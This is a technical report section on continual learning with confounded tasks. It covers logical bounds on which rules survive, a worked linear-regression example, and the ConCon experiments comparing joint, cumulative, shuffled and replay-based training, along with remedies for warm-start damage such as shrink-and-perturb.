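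More tasks of this type would not remove the two open cases. However many confounders there are, training never includes a husky with none of them or another animal with all of them. The effect on accuracy depends on how common such images are at test time. If each confounder is present in half of the test images, independently of the others and of the label, the worst of the four rules is still right 87.5% of the time. If each is present in 90% of them, about 73% of the other animals have all three confounders. The rule $g\vee(c_1\wedge c_2\wedge c_3)$ labels all of those as huskies, so its accuracy on a balanced test set falls to about 64%. A short list of surviving rules therefore doesn't guarantee high accuracy.

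### When only the true rule is left

Busch and colleagues give two conditions that together settle the undetermined cases in the strict design. If at least one confounder is present in every possible image, $c_1\vee\dots\vee c_T$ is always true and the lower bound becomes $g\le r$. If no image can contain all the confounders, $c_1\wedge\dots\wedge c_T$ is always false and the upper bound becomes $r\le g$. When both conditions hold, $g\le r\le g$, so the true rule is the only one that solves every task.

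Lesort's blue and yellow vehicles satisfy both conditions with two tasks, since every vehicle is either blue or yellow. The joint solution therefore doesn't depend on colour, as Lesort had seen without the formalism. The same would be true of three tasks with red, blue and green vehicles, provided that every vehicle has exactly one of these colours and that, in each task, the cars are all one colour and the bikes come in both of the others.

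These two conditions are hard to meet because most confounders are things that an image may or may not contain. A photograph can show both snow and a watermark, or neither. The artificial images that Busch and colleagues made for their experiments meet neither condition, because their confounders are a blue object, a metal object and a large object, which can also appear together or all be absent. If joint training on such images finds the true rule, the data alone did not determine that result.

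The bounds also hold only if the model is right about every image of the permitted kinds, whereas a real task contains a finite sample. If a network memorises 3,000 training images but gets others of the same kind wrong, no bound applies to it. The derivation assumes that $g$ itself makes no errors. With a few wrong labels in the data, no rule would obey all the bounds, and one would have to find the rule that makes the fewest mistakes. Research on invariant prediction, which looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same everywhere, addresses the noisy case.

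### Why remembering the old answer is not enough

A learner with access to both strict tasks can compare the 256 rules that solve the first with the 256 that solve the second and keep the 16 that solve both. In *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) use the same idea to describe continual learning in general. Each task has a set of acceptable solutions, and a learner avoids forgetting if its current solution always lies in the intersection of the sets so far. They proved that, without strong assumptions about the tasks, a learner that always does this generally has to solve an NP-hard problem and needs perfect memory of the past, in a technical sense.

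The husky example shows what a model can lose when it has less memory. Suppose that after the first task, the biologist's model has kept only the rule "snow means husky". The second task includes a watermarked husky on grass. If the old rule must hold for all images, this husky contradicts it, and no new rule can resolve the contradiction. If the model drops the old rule, it can adopt the watermark instead. Ruling out the watermark requires the information that the first collection had unmarked huskies and marked cats. Nothing in the first task required the model to keep that information, because the snow rule worked without it.

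Busch and colleagues give this as the reason a learner trained on tasks in sequence can miss the true rule even when joint training on the same data would find it. They call this failure insidious continual confounding. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that the need for memory also explains why replay tends to outperform penalties on weight changes.

Perfect memory alone does not ensure that a learner finds the true rule. Knoblauch and colleagues' definition requires a learner to solve all past tasks, but the rule "any confounder seen so far" also solves them at every point in a disjoint sequence. A criterion based only on past tasks therefore cannot distinguish this rule from the true one.

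### What order does to a linear model

The logic describes which rules fit, but says nothing about how training moves from one task to the next. For linear models with squared loss, that movement has a simple geometry. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, study a model with more weights than a task can determine, so that many settings of the weights have zero loss. Gradient descent, if it runs to convergence, ends at the setting closest to where it started:

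$$w_t=\arg\min_w\|w-w_{t-1}\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad X_t w=y_t .$$

Each row of $X_t$ is an example from task $t$, and $y_t$ contains the labels. Training on a new task projects the old weights onto the set of solutions for that task. Joint training from zero weights gives the shortest weight vector that solves all the tasks. More recent theory still uses this description. According to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026), it also covers linear classification with weak regularisation if one model can separate the classes in all the tasks.

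In an example invented for this report, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One input is the true feature and always equals $y$. Each task also has its own confounder, which equals $2y$ in that task and is $+2$ or $-2$ at random in the others. This setup resembles the strict design. The model computes a weighted sum of the inputs, with weight $a$ on the true feature and $b_t$ on the confounder of task $t$, and predicts the sign of the sum. The factor of 2 makes the confounder easier to learn than the true feature, because the gradient for a weight grows with the size of its input.

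To have zero loss on task 1, the model needs $a+2b_1=1$ and zero weight on the other confounders, which are noise there. Starting from zero, the closest solution is $a=0.2$ and $b_1=0.4$. In task 2, the old confounder is noise, so $b_1$ has to go to zero, and the new condition is $a+2b_2=1$. The true feature already contributes 0.2. Of the missing 0.8, projection supplies one fifth through $a$ and the rest through the new confounder. That gives $a=0.36$ and $b_2=0.32$. Every new task closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so after $n$ tasks

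$$a=1-0.8^{\,n}.$$

| After task | Weight on the true feature | Weight on the current confounder | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on unconfounded data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.256 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.590 | 0.205 | 100% | 100% |

On unconfounded data, the latest confounder agrees with the label half of the time. After task 3, when it disagrees, the true feature contributes 0.488 in the right direction and the confounder 0.512 in the wrong one, so the model makes a mistake. After task 4, the true feature always outweighs the confounder, so accuracy jumps from chance to perfect even though the weights have changed steadily from the beginning. Someone who looked only at accuracy after task 3 would conclude that the model had learned nothing about the true rule.

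Joint training on any two of the tasks finds the true rule immediately. For example, task 1 requires $b_2=0$ and task 2 requires $b_1=0$, which leaves $a=1$. After three tasks, joint training is always right, while sequential training is no better than chance. This is a small example of insidious continual confounding. The effect lasts longer if the confounder is stronger. With $3y$ in place of $2y$, each task closes only a tenth of the gap, and sequential training needs seven tasks instead of four.

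Cumulative training also finds the true rule as soon as it has two tasks. Only one setting of the weights has zero loss on both, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point. The linear model therefore can't explain why cumulative training did worse than joint training on the foxes and jellyfish. Unlike the linear model, a deep network builds its features during the first task and may reach different solutions from different starting weights, even when the final data are the same.

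### The linear model with confounders that disappear

Suppose instead that each confounder is zero outside its own task, as in the disjoint design. Task $t$ then requires only $a+2b_t=1$ and says nothing about the other confounders. Many settings solve all the tasks, and joint training on $T$ of them picks the shortest, which has

$$a=\frac{T}{T+4},\qquad b_t=\frac{2}{T+4}.$$

With three tasks, the true feature gets a weight of $3/7$, or about 0.43. On test data where all three confounders take random values of $\pm2$, the model predicts whichever sign most of the confounders have, so its accuracy is 50%. This is a linear analogue of the "any confounder" rule. Adding tasks helps here because each confounder is then useful in a smaller share of the data, while the true feature is useful in all of it. With ten tasks, the weight rises to about 0.71 and accuracy to 83%.

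Training in order is slightly better than joint training in this version. The weight on the true feature again goes from 0.2 to 0.36 to 0.488, which is more than the 3/7 from joint training. The old confounders keep their weights, so the model still labels every image from the first two tasks correctly. After three tasks, its accuracy on unconfounded data is 62.5%. Training on a sequence of confounded tasks is not always worse than training on the same data jointly, so researchers who compare the two need to state which design they use.

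Even in linear models, forgetting is a separate quantity from distance to the joint solution, which is the solution that training on all tasks together would find. Evron and colleagues show that, if some setting of the weights solves all tasks, training on a new task never moves the weights further from the joint solution. They also give a bound on forgetting that doesn't depend on the data when the same tasks repeat in a cycle, but progress towards the joint solution can still be arbitrarily slow. For tasks in random order, *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* gives a bound on expected forgetting after $k$ tasks that is proportional to $1/k$. Neither bound implies that a model that has stopped forgetting is near the joint solution.

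### Which of the allowed rules a network learns

After one strict task, 256 rules fit the data, and only one of them uses the confounder alone. A learner that chose among them at random would almost never pick that rule. Networks often learn it, so they must be strongly biased toward some rules over others that fit equally well.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured such preferences for true-or-false functions of seven inputs. They drew the weights of a network at random many times and recorded which function the network computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. The probability of a function $f$ fell off roughly as

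$$P(f)\lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $K(f)$ measures how long a description $f$ needs, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs, which leaves $2^{64}$ functions that fit. The networks with a strong preference for simplicity most often learned a function simpler than the correct one. A learner with no preference did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs.

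This supports an argument that Busch and colleagues make for the strict design. Every rule that remains possible in that design either is $g$ or contains $g$ plus something about the confounders, so $g$ is the simplest and a network should favour it. In the disjoint design, the same preference for simplicity can lead a network to learn the wrong rule. "Blue, metal or large" does not contain $g$, and it may well be simpler for a network to learn if $g$ itself combines several properties.

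The argument is plausible but informal. Mingard and colleagues gave their networks the true-or-false inputs directly, but a network that takes pixels as input has to compute $g$ and the confounders first. How simple each one is for the network then depends on how hard it is to extract from an image, and even one with a short formula may be hard to extract.

The training algorithm also affects which rule a model learns. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight. The task has a complex feature that always predicts the label and a simpler, spurious feature that correlates with the label. Three-layer networks trained with SGD relied heavily on the spurious feature. With the same data, network and starting procedure, training with Adam led to more use of the true feature and clearly higher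 accuracy on test data.

### When the confounder is sometimes wrong

All the bounds so far assume that the confounder perfectly predicts the label within its own task. A few huskies on grass and a few cats in snow break that assumption. With such exceptions, a single strict task can show all 16 combinations, and $g$ is then the only rule that fits it without error. A disjoint sequence with exceptions determines the label for every combination with at most one confounder, which leaves 256 rules after three tasks instead of 4,096. All 256 agree with $g$ unless two or more confounders appear together, and none ignores the animal.

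*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes these exceptions as examples that a learner can exploit to avoid the spurious feature, but training may end before it does so. In the linear model with strict tasks, suppose the confounder of the first task has the wrong sign in 1% of the examples. The only solution with zero loss is then $a=1$ and $b_1=0$, so training to convergence finds the true rule within one task. But gradient descent adjusts the sum $a+2b_1$ about 156 times as fast as it shifts weight from the confounder to the true feature. It first arrives near $a=0.2$ and $b_1=0.4$, the same place as with a perfect confounder, where it gets about 99% of the training examples right. It then drifts towards the true rule, and halving the share of exceptions roughly doubles the time this takes. If training on the task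 stops early, the model ends up about where it would have without the exceptions.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, observed a similar delay in small neural networks. They built inputs from strings of $+1$ and $-1$. The label was a complex function of some entries, and a simpler, spurious function of other entries agreed with it in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples. They measured how long a two-layer network took to learn the complex function. A weak or moderate correlation made little difference, but beyond a certain value of $\lambda$ the time rose sharply. Even when the simpler function agreed with the label in 99% of the examples, the network eventually learned the complex function perfectly.

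Those networks could draw fresh examples for as long as necessary. Qiu and colleagues found that with a limited data set, slower learning of the true function also led to worse final performance. Each task in a sequence has limited data and limited training time, so a strong but imperfect confounder can have much the same effect on a model as a perfect one. This is consistent with Lesort's results with coloured squares, where the ordinary methods did comparatively well once a quarter or more of the images had no square.

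Qiu and colleagues found that the networks did not unlearn the spurious function when they learned the true one. Separate groups of neurons came to handle the two functions. Most of the neurons for the spurious function continued to compute it after the network had mastered the true one, and their connections to the output stayed stable, especially when the correlation was strong. A network can therefore finish a task with nearly the right answers and still have neurons that detect the old confounder when it starts the next task.

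## What networks learn from confounded tasks: the ConCon experiments

A network can classify every training image correctly without using the true rule after disjoint tasks, but not after strict tasks. To find out which rule a network will learn in each case, Busch and colleagues built ConCon, a dataset of 63,000 computer-generated images in which they controlled the confounders.

### Scenes with four objects

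Each picture shows a scene of four objects. Each object is a small or large cube, sphere or cylinder, made of metal or rubber, in one of eight colours. In all tasks, the ground-truth rule is that a scene is positive if it contains a sphere and a small cube, and negative otherwise. The confounder is a blue object in the first task, a metal object in the second and a large object in the third. In the first task, for example, every positive scene contains a blue object and no negative scene does.

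In the strict version, metal and large objects can also appear in the first task, in scenes of either class. In the disjoint version, the first task contains only small rubber objects, and some of the objects in positive scenes are blue. Each version has three tasks of 9,000 images, and each class in a task has 3,000 images for training, 750 for validation and 750 for testing. A seventh set of the same size is unconfounded. Busch and colleagues used artificial scenes because photographs often contain several spurious correlations, and a network that stops relying on one may still rely on another that nobody has noticed.

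The ConCon experiments used two models, a ResNet-18 that learns everything from the pixels and a neuro-symbolic model with two parts. The first part, trained in advance on similar scenes, turns a picture into a description of its objects and their properties. Only the second part is trained on ConCon, where it learns to predict the label from this description. After training on the unconfounded set, the ResNet reached 97.0% accuracy and the neuro-symbolic model 80.3%, so the rule is learnable.

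The main comparison covers eleven ways of training, with five random seeds for each. Four of them differ only in how the data arrive: plain sequential, cumulative, joint and "shuffled" training. Shuffled training mixes the images of all three tasks, divides them at random into three portions, and then trains cumulatively on the portions. The other seven are continual-learning methods, five of which use a buffer of 100 images:

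- ER is ordinary replay.
- DER also stores the network's earlier outputs for the images in the buffer and penalises changes to them.
- FROMP stores images close to the decision boundary of an old task and penalises changes to the network's outputs on them.
- BGS balances the buffer across labels and known spurious features.
- GDumb trains a new network for each task, using only the buffer.

The remaining two are EWC and progressive neural networks. Progressive neural networks add a subnetwork for each task and, when a test image's task is known, use the subnetwork for that task. The table gives the ResNet's accuracy in per cent at the end of training.

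| Training | Disjoint: task 1 | Disjoint: unconfounded | Strict: task 1 | Strict: unconfounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential | 50.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 | 50.0 |
| EWC | 50.1 | 47.7 | 49.1 | 50.0 |
| ER | 100.0 | 50.1 | 54.6 | 51.0 |
| DER | 99.2 | 50.2 | 52.8 | 49.1 |
| FROMP | 99.2 | 50.2 | 67.8 | 51.1 |
| BGS | 95.1 | 50.4 | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| GDumb | 63.6 | 48.8 | 57.5 | 50.4 |
| Progressive networks | 100.0 | 47.9 | 100.0 | 49.2 |
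| Cumulative | 100.0 | 49.9 | 85.9 | 72.6 |
| Shuffled | 100.0 | 50.0 | 95.2 | 89.5 |
| Joint | 100.0 | 50.0 | 98.2 | 95.7 |

### Disjoint tasks: nothing forgotten, nothing learned about the rule

With only 100 stored images, ordinary replay kept the ResNet's accuracy at 100% on the first disjoint task and 99.6% on the second, which is a success by the usual standard of continual learning. But on unconfounded scenes, the same network did no better than chance. Neither model did better with any other method, including joint training, which uses all the tasks at once and so rules out forgetting and task order as causes.

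The rule "positive if any confounder is present" explains this. If the properties of each object are drawn uniformly, the chance that an object is neither blue nor metal nor large is $\frac{7}{8}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2}=\frac{7}{32}$. The chance that this holds for all four objects is

$$\left(\tfrac{7}{32}\right)^4\approx 0.002 .$$

About 99.8% of random scenes therefore contain at least one confounder. A network with this rule labels nearly every unconfounded scene as positive, so it gets nearly all the positive scenes right and nearly all the negative ones wrong.

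Busch and colleagues checked this by measuring accuracy on the two classes separately. After the first task, accuracy was around 50% for both classes. The rule "blue" would give roughly this result, since about 41% of random scenes contain a blue object. After the second and third tasks, the networks labelled almost all unconfounded scenes as positive. Overall accuracy was about 50% throughout, so Busch and colleagues would not have detected the change of rule from it alone.

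The separate accuracies also help narrow down which rule the networks learned. "Exactly one confounder" fits the disjoint training data as well as "any confounder" does, but only about 7% of random scenes have exactly one. A network using that rule would label almost all of them negative, which the results contradict.

The negative scenes in all three disjoint tasks look alike because they contain only small rubber objects, none of them blue. A network can therefore end up with the "any confounder" rule by learning this one appearance and classifying everything else as positive, without learning the three confounders separately. That may be why so few stored images were enough to prevent forgetting.

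Plain sequential training did cause forgetting, and its errors have the same explanation. After the third task, a network that relies on large objects labels every scene from the first task negative, because none of them contains a large object. Half of those scenes are negative, so its accuracy is the 50.0% shown in the table.

### Strict tasks: the order matters

The ResNet trained jointly on the strict tasks reached 95.7% accuracy on unconfounded scenes, although every one of those tasks had a shortcut. This is close to the 97.0% from training on a third as many unconfounded images.

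The training data did not fully determine this result. Under uniform sampling, about 37% of the negative unconfounded scenes contain a blue, a metal and a large object, and the strict tasks do not determine the label of such scenes. A network that solved all three tasks but got every undetermined scene wrong would score about 81%. The jointly trained ResNet did much better, as one would expect if networks tend to learn the true rule because it is the simplest one that fits the training data.

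Ordinary replay, which had worked well on the disjoint tasks, reached 51.0% on unconfounded scenes. It also no longer prevented forgetting, and accuracy fell to 54.6% on the first task and 59.6% on the second. The other continual-learning methods did no better on unconfounded scenes, and neither did BGS, even though it uses information about the confounders. Generative replay, in which the model generates imitations of old images instead of storing the originals, scored 49.3% in a separate experiment.

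These networks mostly relied on the confounder of the latest task. About 94% of random scenes contain a large object, and about 94% contain a metal one, so a network that relies on either feature will label most scenes positive. Consistent with this, Busch and colleagues found that most errors after the second and third tasks were on negative scenes. After the first task, when the confounder was blue, which is less common, errors were more evenly divided between positive and negative scenes.

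The progressive networks forgot nothing but scored only 49.2% on unconfounded scenes. They had learned a separate shortcut for each task, and an image's task identity was enough to select the right shortcut.

The result for replay is weak evidence about larger buffers. A hundred old images are few next to the 6,000 training images of a new task, and a ResNet can easily memorise them. Busch and colleagues expected buffers between 100 images and all the earlier data to give results in between, but they didn't test any. It is therefore unknown how many stored images it takes to expose the shortcuts.

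### Insidious continual confounding

With cumulative training, the ResNet reached only 72.6% on unconfounded scenes, 23.1 percentage points below joint training on the same data. A small buffer cannot explain this gap, because cumulative training keeps all the images.

Insidious continual confounding occurs when joint training finds the ground-truth rule but training on the same tasks in order does not. The strict tasks meet this definition with the ResNet, but the disjoint tasks do not, because joint training fails on them too. On the strict tasks, the most informative comparison is between joint and cumulative training, because both end up with the same information.

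An accuracy of 72.6% is also below the 81% that the worst possible solution to all three tasks would achieve. The network had therefore failed to solve the tasks, rather than solving them with a wrong rule that the data allow. It classified only 85.9%, 91.0% and 88.8% of the test scenes correctly in the three confounded tasks. These figures are less impressive than they look, because a rule that labels a scene positive whenever it contains both a metal object and a large object would get about 80% of the same scenes right without using the ground-truth rule.

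The neuro-symbolic model was almost as accurate on unconfounded scenes after cumulative training (69.9%) as after joint training (70.8%). With ordinary replay it reached 61.2%, ten points more than the ResNet. So whether a sequence of tasks is insidiously confounded depends on the model as well as the data.

One plausible reason is that the part of the neuro-symbolic model that describes objects never changes, so a first task with blue objects cannot make it worse at recognising spheres. In the ResNet, the first task changes all the layers. But the two models differ in many other ways, and the neuro-symbolic model's accuracy had less room to fall, since it reached only 80.3% even with unconfounded training. A cleaner test would be to freeze the early layers of a pre-trained ResNet and train the rest on ConCon.

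### Two explanations that both predict overfitting

By the end of cumulative training, the ResNet classified 99.7% of its training scenes correctly, so the problem was not simply too little training. Its accuracy on validation scenes of the same kind was much lower. Busch and colleagues conclude that cumulative training leads to far more severe overfitting than joint training, and they suggest further research into why. They apply this conclusion to both models, but the neuro-symbolic model's test accuracy was nearly identical after the two kinds of training.

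One possible explanation is that features learned for early confounders persist. After the first task, the network labels scenes by whether they contain something blue. This rule gives the wrong label for many scenes in the second task, but the network can keep it and memorise the exceptions. This is plausible because Qiu and colleagues found that neurons for a spurious function survive after a network has learned the true one.

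Confounding may also have little to do with the overfitting. A network that continues training on a larger set of data may generalise worse than a fresh network, whatever it learned before. This would produce the same high training accuracy and low test accuracy, so the overfitting alone is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

### Warm starts without confounders

Training that starts from the weights of an earlier model is called a warm start. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) showed that it can lower accuracy on held-out images even when the data distribution stays the same. They split CIFAR-10 at random into two halves, trained a ResNet-18 on the first half until it converged, and then continued training on all the data. With the Adam optimiser, the warm-started network reached 74.4% accuracy on held-out images, whereas a network trained on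 all the data from the start reached 78.0%. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 35.0% and 41.4%. Because the split was random, no spurious feature predicted the label in one half but not the other.

The damage appeared even when the first round lasted only a few epochs (passes through the data). Penalizing large weights helped both kinds of training but did not close the gap between them. Logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, was barely affected. This fits the linear model of strict tasks, where cumulative training finds the true rule from any starting point.

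Ash and Adams noticed that, at the start of the second round, images the network had not seen before produced much larger gradients than those it had already fitted. Their remedy, shrink-and-perturb, makes the two more equal. Before each new round, it replaces every weight $\theta_i$ by

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \lambda\,\theta_i + p_i,\qquad p_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),$$

where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and $p_i$ is a small amount of random noise. In an experiment where CIFAR-10 images arrived a thousand at a time, $\lambda=0.6$ gave the same accuracy as starting afresh each time, with much less training.

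The effect of shrinking is easiest to see in a network with ReLU activations and no bias terms or batch normalisation. Multiplying the weights of all $L$ layers by $\lambda$ multiplies the outputs by $\lambda^L$. Each image keeps its predicted label, but the network is less confident in it. With three layers and $\lambda=0.6$, a margin of 5 falls to about 1.1, and the factor $1/(1+e^m)$ that scales the gradient rises from 0.007 to 0.25, so images the network had already fitted can again influence what it learns.

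In a confounded network, shrinking alone would leave the blue rule intact because it would not change the predicted labels, but the scenes that the network had fitted by colour would again provide a signal for learning shapes. Shrink-and-perturb might therefore help under either explanation of the ConCon gap, so its success would not show which one is right. Busch and colleagues did not test it.

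### What shuffled training separates

Shuffled training provides most of the comparison needed to test whether warm starts alone explain cumulative training's poor results. Like cumulative training, it has three stages and continues from the old weights with a growing set of data, but no stage has a confounder of its own. The ResNet scored 89.5% on unconfounded scenes after shuffled training and 72.6% after cumulative training. If warm starts were the whole explanation, both scores should be equally low.

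Of the 23.1-point gap between joint and cumulative training, training in stages thus accounts for 6.2 points, and aligning the confounders with the stages accounts for the other 16.9. Across five runs of each, the standard deviation was 4.6 points for shuffled training and 5.8 for cumulative training. The larger part of the gap therefore has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The smaller part is less certain, with a standard error of about 2.3 points, but it is similar in size to the gaps that Ash and Adams found.

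Busch and colleagues can therefore reasonably attribute most of the ConCon gap to the arrangement of the confounders. Their experiments with photographs do not support the same conclusion, because the 2.4-point gap for the foxes and jellyfish is small enough that a warm start alone could produce it.

They also ran a larger version with 24 ImageNet categories. Each of its three tasks added two classes of four categories each, one of four-legged animals and one of other things. The first task contrasted white animals such as polar bears with blue things such as jellyfish and blue jays. Later tasks put white with snowmobiles and blue with hippos. After all three tasks, accuracy in per cent was:

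| Training | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 76.3 | 78.5 | 84.4 |
| Joint | 83.5 | 86.3 | 86.3 |

The average gap is 5.6 points, slightly less than the 6.4 points for an ordinary warm start on CIFAR-100. The two experiments with photographs don't include shuffled training, so they cannot separate the effect of the colours. They also lack an unconfounded test set. If the test photographs have the same typical colours as the training ones, relying on colour may even help a network. These experiments show that the order of training can matter for natural images, but not that confounding is the reason.

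### What else shuffling changes

Shuffling detaches the confounders from the stages, but it also removes the abrupt change in the data between stages. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that networks lose less of their ability to learn new tasks when the data change gradually. The abrupt changes could therefore account for part of the 16.9 points.

Shuffling also makes the first stage harder. With the blue shortcut, the ResNet got 100% of the first task's test scenes right, but after the first shuffled portion, its accuracy on the same scenes was 79.9%. Since no single confounder solves a mixed portion, training pushes the network to start learning about spheres and small cubes right away. In cumulative training, it can finish the first stage without learning anything about them. That could do lasting harm even if the network later stopped using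 colour.

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, found harm of this kind. They trained small networks of different widths on pictures of digits, clothes or Japanese characters. One group started with the correct labels and the other with real images that had fixed random labels. Both groups then went through the same second phase, mostly with correct labels. The measure of harm is the difference in final error,

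$$\Delta_{\text{prim}}(N)=\lim_{t\to\infty}\Bigl[\ell\bigl(\theta^{(N)}_{\text{ood}}(t)\bigr)-\ell\bigl(\theta^{(N)}_{\text{tgt}}(t)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $t$ the number of training steps, and $\ell$ the error on the correctly labelled data. The subscripts stand for a start with the random labels ("ood", out of distribution) and with the target data ("tgt"). In practice, they trained until the error stopped changing.

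Narrow networks trained first on random labels still performed much worse on the task, although networks of the same size could learn it when they trained on it from the start. In wide networks, the difference almost disappeared. Networks of all sizes ended up with low accuracy on the random labels, so the early training still impaired the narrow ones even though their answers no longer reflected it. Harwani and Zheng also found that the narrow networks reused more of the units that had been most active in the first phase. A wider ResNet might therefore show a smaller gap on ConCon.

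*On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025) describes an experiment that is closer to confounding, though Pawlak designed it to study damaged images. In the first phase, Pawlak corrupted the images of only some CIFAR-10 classes, which made the damage a clue to the class. In the second phase, all the images were clean. Afterwards, the network often confused the two groups of classes, but made no such extra mistakes among the classes whose images had always been clean.

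The network often mistook images of the other classes for images of the classes that damage had first identified. If it had simply kept the rule "damaged images belong to these classes", it should have assigned too few clean images to them. The early clue still affected its predictions, but not through that rule. Perhaps the network had never properly learned to tell the two groups apart by their content, because at first it could use the damage instead.

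### Remedies that may carry over

The ResNet fitted its training data almost perfectly at every stage of cumulative training, so it could still reduce the training loss. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) shows that this ability is not enough for good accuracy on unseen images. Methods designed to preserve it made warm-started networks fit new data faster but did not improve that accuracy. Shrinking the weights towards their initial values improved it on all the data sets tested. In the same paper, augmenting the training images recovered much of the lost accuracy, but not all of it.

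Resetting weights can work too. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) compared several remedies for networks that first train on half the data. Shrink-and-perturb and resetting the last layer both did well, and with a larger network (VGG-16) they sometimes outperformed training from scratch. The paper reports that its own method, which rescales the weights, was more accurate than shrink-and-perturb in some cases. Ash and Adams had found that shrinking only the last layer was not enough, so the success of a last-layer reset may depend on the network.

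Other researchers have obtained similar results by changing the learning rate. Pawlak trained a ResNet-18 on a small part of CIFAR-10 and then on all of it, steadily lowering the learning rate. Raising the rate to its initial value before the second phase eliminated the gap. It also greatly reduced the harm from a first phase in which all the images were blurred, but it worked less well when the damage affected only some of the classes. It may therefore work less well on ConCon, where the early clue also depends on the class.

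*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) explains why the nominal learning rate can be misleading. In many networks, the effect of an update depends on its size relative to the size of the weights. With Adam, this relative size, called the effective learning rate, is roughly $\eta/\lVert\theta\rVert$, where $\eta$ is the nominal learning rate and $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the overall size of the weights. It therefore falls as the weights grow, even if $\eta$ stays constant.

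Lyle and colleagues kept the weights at a constant size and raised the learning rate again when new data arrived. Networks that had started with 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 then reached the same final accuracy. The researchers also measured larger changes in the networks' internal features during the second phase, which would be necessary for shape to replace colour. But raising the rate only makes features easier to overwrite and does not determine whether the new ones will be better. There is no reason to expect better features on disjoint tasks, where joint training also fails.

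Harwani and Zheng instead bring some of the later data forward. In their "exposure therapy", each ordinary batch has a fixed chance of being replaced by one from the later data (30% in their experiments with language models). This reduced the harm from training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish before English. The method resembles shuffled training on ConCon and has the same limitation, because a continual learner does not have the later data in advance.

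### An experiment to separate the remaining causes

Harwani and Zheng's design, with different first phases and an identical second one, could be applied directly to ConCon. The second phase would use the combined data of all three strict tasks, with the same number of updates and the same learning rate for every network. Only the first 6,000 training images would differ:

| First phase | Abrupt change afterwards | Shortcut in the first phase | Shortcut feature seen again |
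|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the combined data | no | no | no |
| A blue object in every scene, whatever its class | yes | no | no |
| A coloured frame around every positive scene | yes | yes | no |
| The original first task, with blue as the confounder | yes | yes | yes |

If only the warm start mattered, all four groups would end up equally far below a network trained jointly from scratch. If abrupt change does additional harm, the second group should do worse than the first. A further drop in the third group would mean that an easy first phase does harm by keeping the network from learning about shapes. The fourth group would have to do worse still to provide good evidence that the network continues to rely on blue in particular. This last comparison is fair only if the frame is about as easy to learn as the blue objects.

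A simpler check requires no new training. Busch and colleagues report accuracy separately for positive and negative scenes, but one could also divide the unconfounded test scenes by whether they contain a blue object. A cumulatively trained ResNet that still relies on blue should make most of its mistakes on negative scenes with a blue object and positive scenes without one. If its mistakes are unrelated to blue objects, the early confounder may have impaired learning even though the network no longer relies on it.

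## Transfer of a spurious dependence between tasks

Every task in ConCon has its own shortcut. In other sequences, one task may have a strong spurious feature while several others do not. A model that learns to rely on the feature in that task may then rely on it in the others, even though training on their data alone would not cause this. Papers on this problem usually call such a dependence a bias.

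Suppose a model learns to tell young faces from old ones. In one task, nearly all the young faces belong to women and nearly all the old ones to men, while the other tasks are balanced. Forward transfer occurs if training on the biased task makes the model rely on gender in a later, balanced task. Backward transfer occurs if it makes the model rely on gender in a balanced task that it learned earlier.

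Backward transfer need not cause forgetting. For example, a model might correctly label 80% of the faces in every group before the biased task, then 95% of the old men and young women but only 65% of the young men and old women after it. If the four groups are equally large, its overall accuracy is still 80%, so the usual measure shows no forgetting. A drop from 80% to 60% in every group would be forgetting without any transfer of bias.

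### One biased task among clean ones

Lee, Jung and Moon (2024), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, measured transfer in both directions. They trained on each sequence twice, changing only how biased one task was, and compared the two resulting models on a different task that was always unbiased. They used three sets of images:

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Spurious feature | What changes between tasks |
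|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100S | One of ten classes, with the task known | Colour or greyscale | The classes |
| CelebA2 | Young or old | Gender | Mouth closed or slightly open |
| Split ImageNet-100C | One of all the classes seen so far | Noise in the image | The classes |

The bias has seven levels. In Split CIFAR-100S, half of each class's training images are greyscale at level 0. At level 6, half of the classes are 99% greyscale and the other half are 99% colour. The levels are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so the majority format makes up about 63% of each class at level 2 and about 79% at level 4. Even at level 6, 1% of each class's images are exceptions, so colour is a spurious feature here but not a confounder.

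To measure how much a model $h$ relies on colour, Lee and colleagues take the test images that it classifies correctly and switch each one between colour and greyscale. The measure is the share of answers that become wrong:

$$\text{BMR}(h)=\frac{\#\{i: h(x_i)=y_i \text{ and } h(x_i^*)\neq y_i\}}{\#\{i: h(x_i)=y_i\}},$$

where $x_i^*$ is the switched version of image $x_i$. A face does not have a version with the other gender, so for CelebA2 they use the gap in accuracy between men and women of the same age class, averaged over the two classes.

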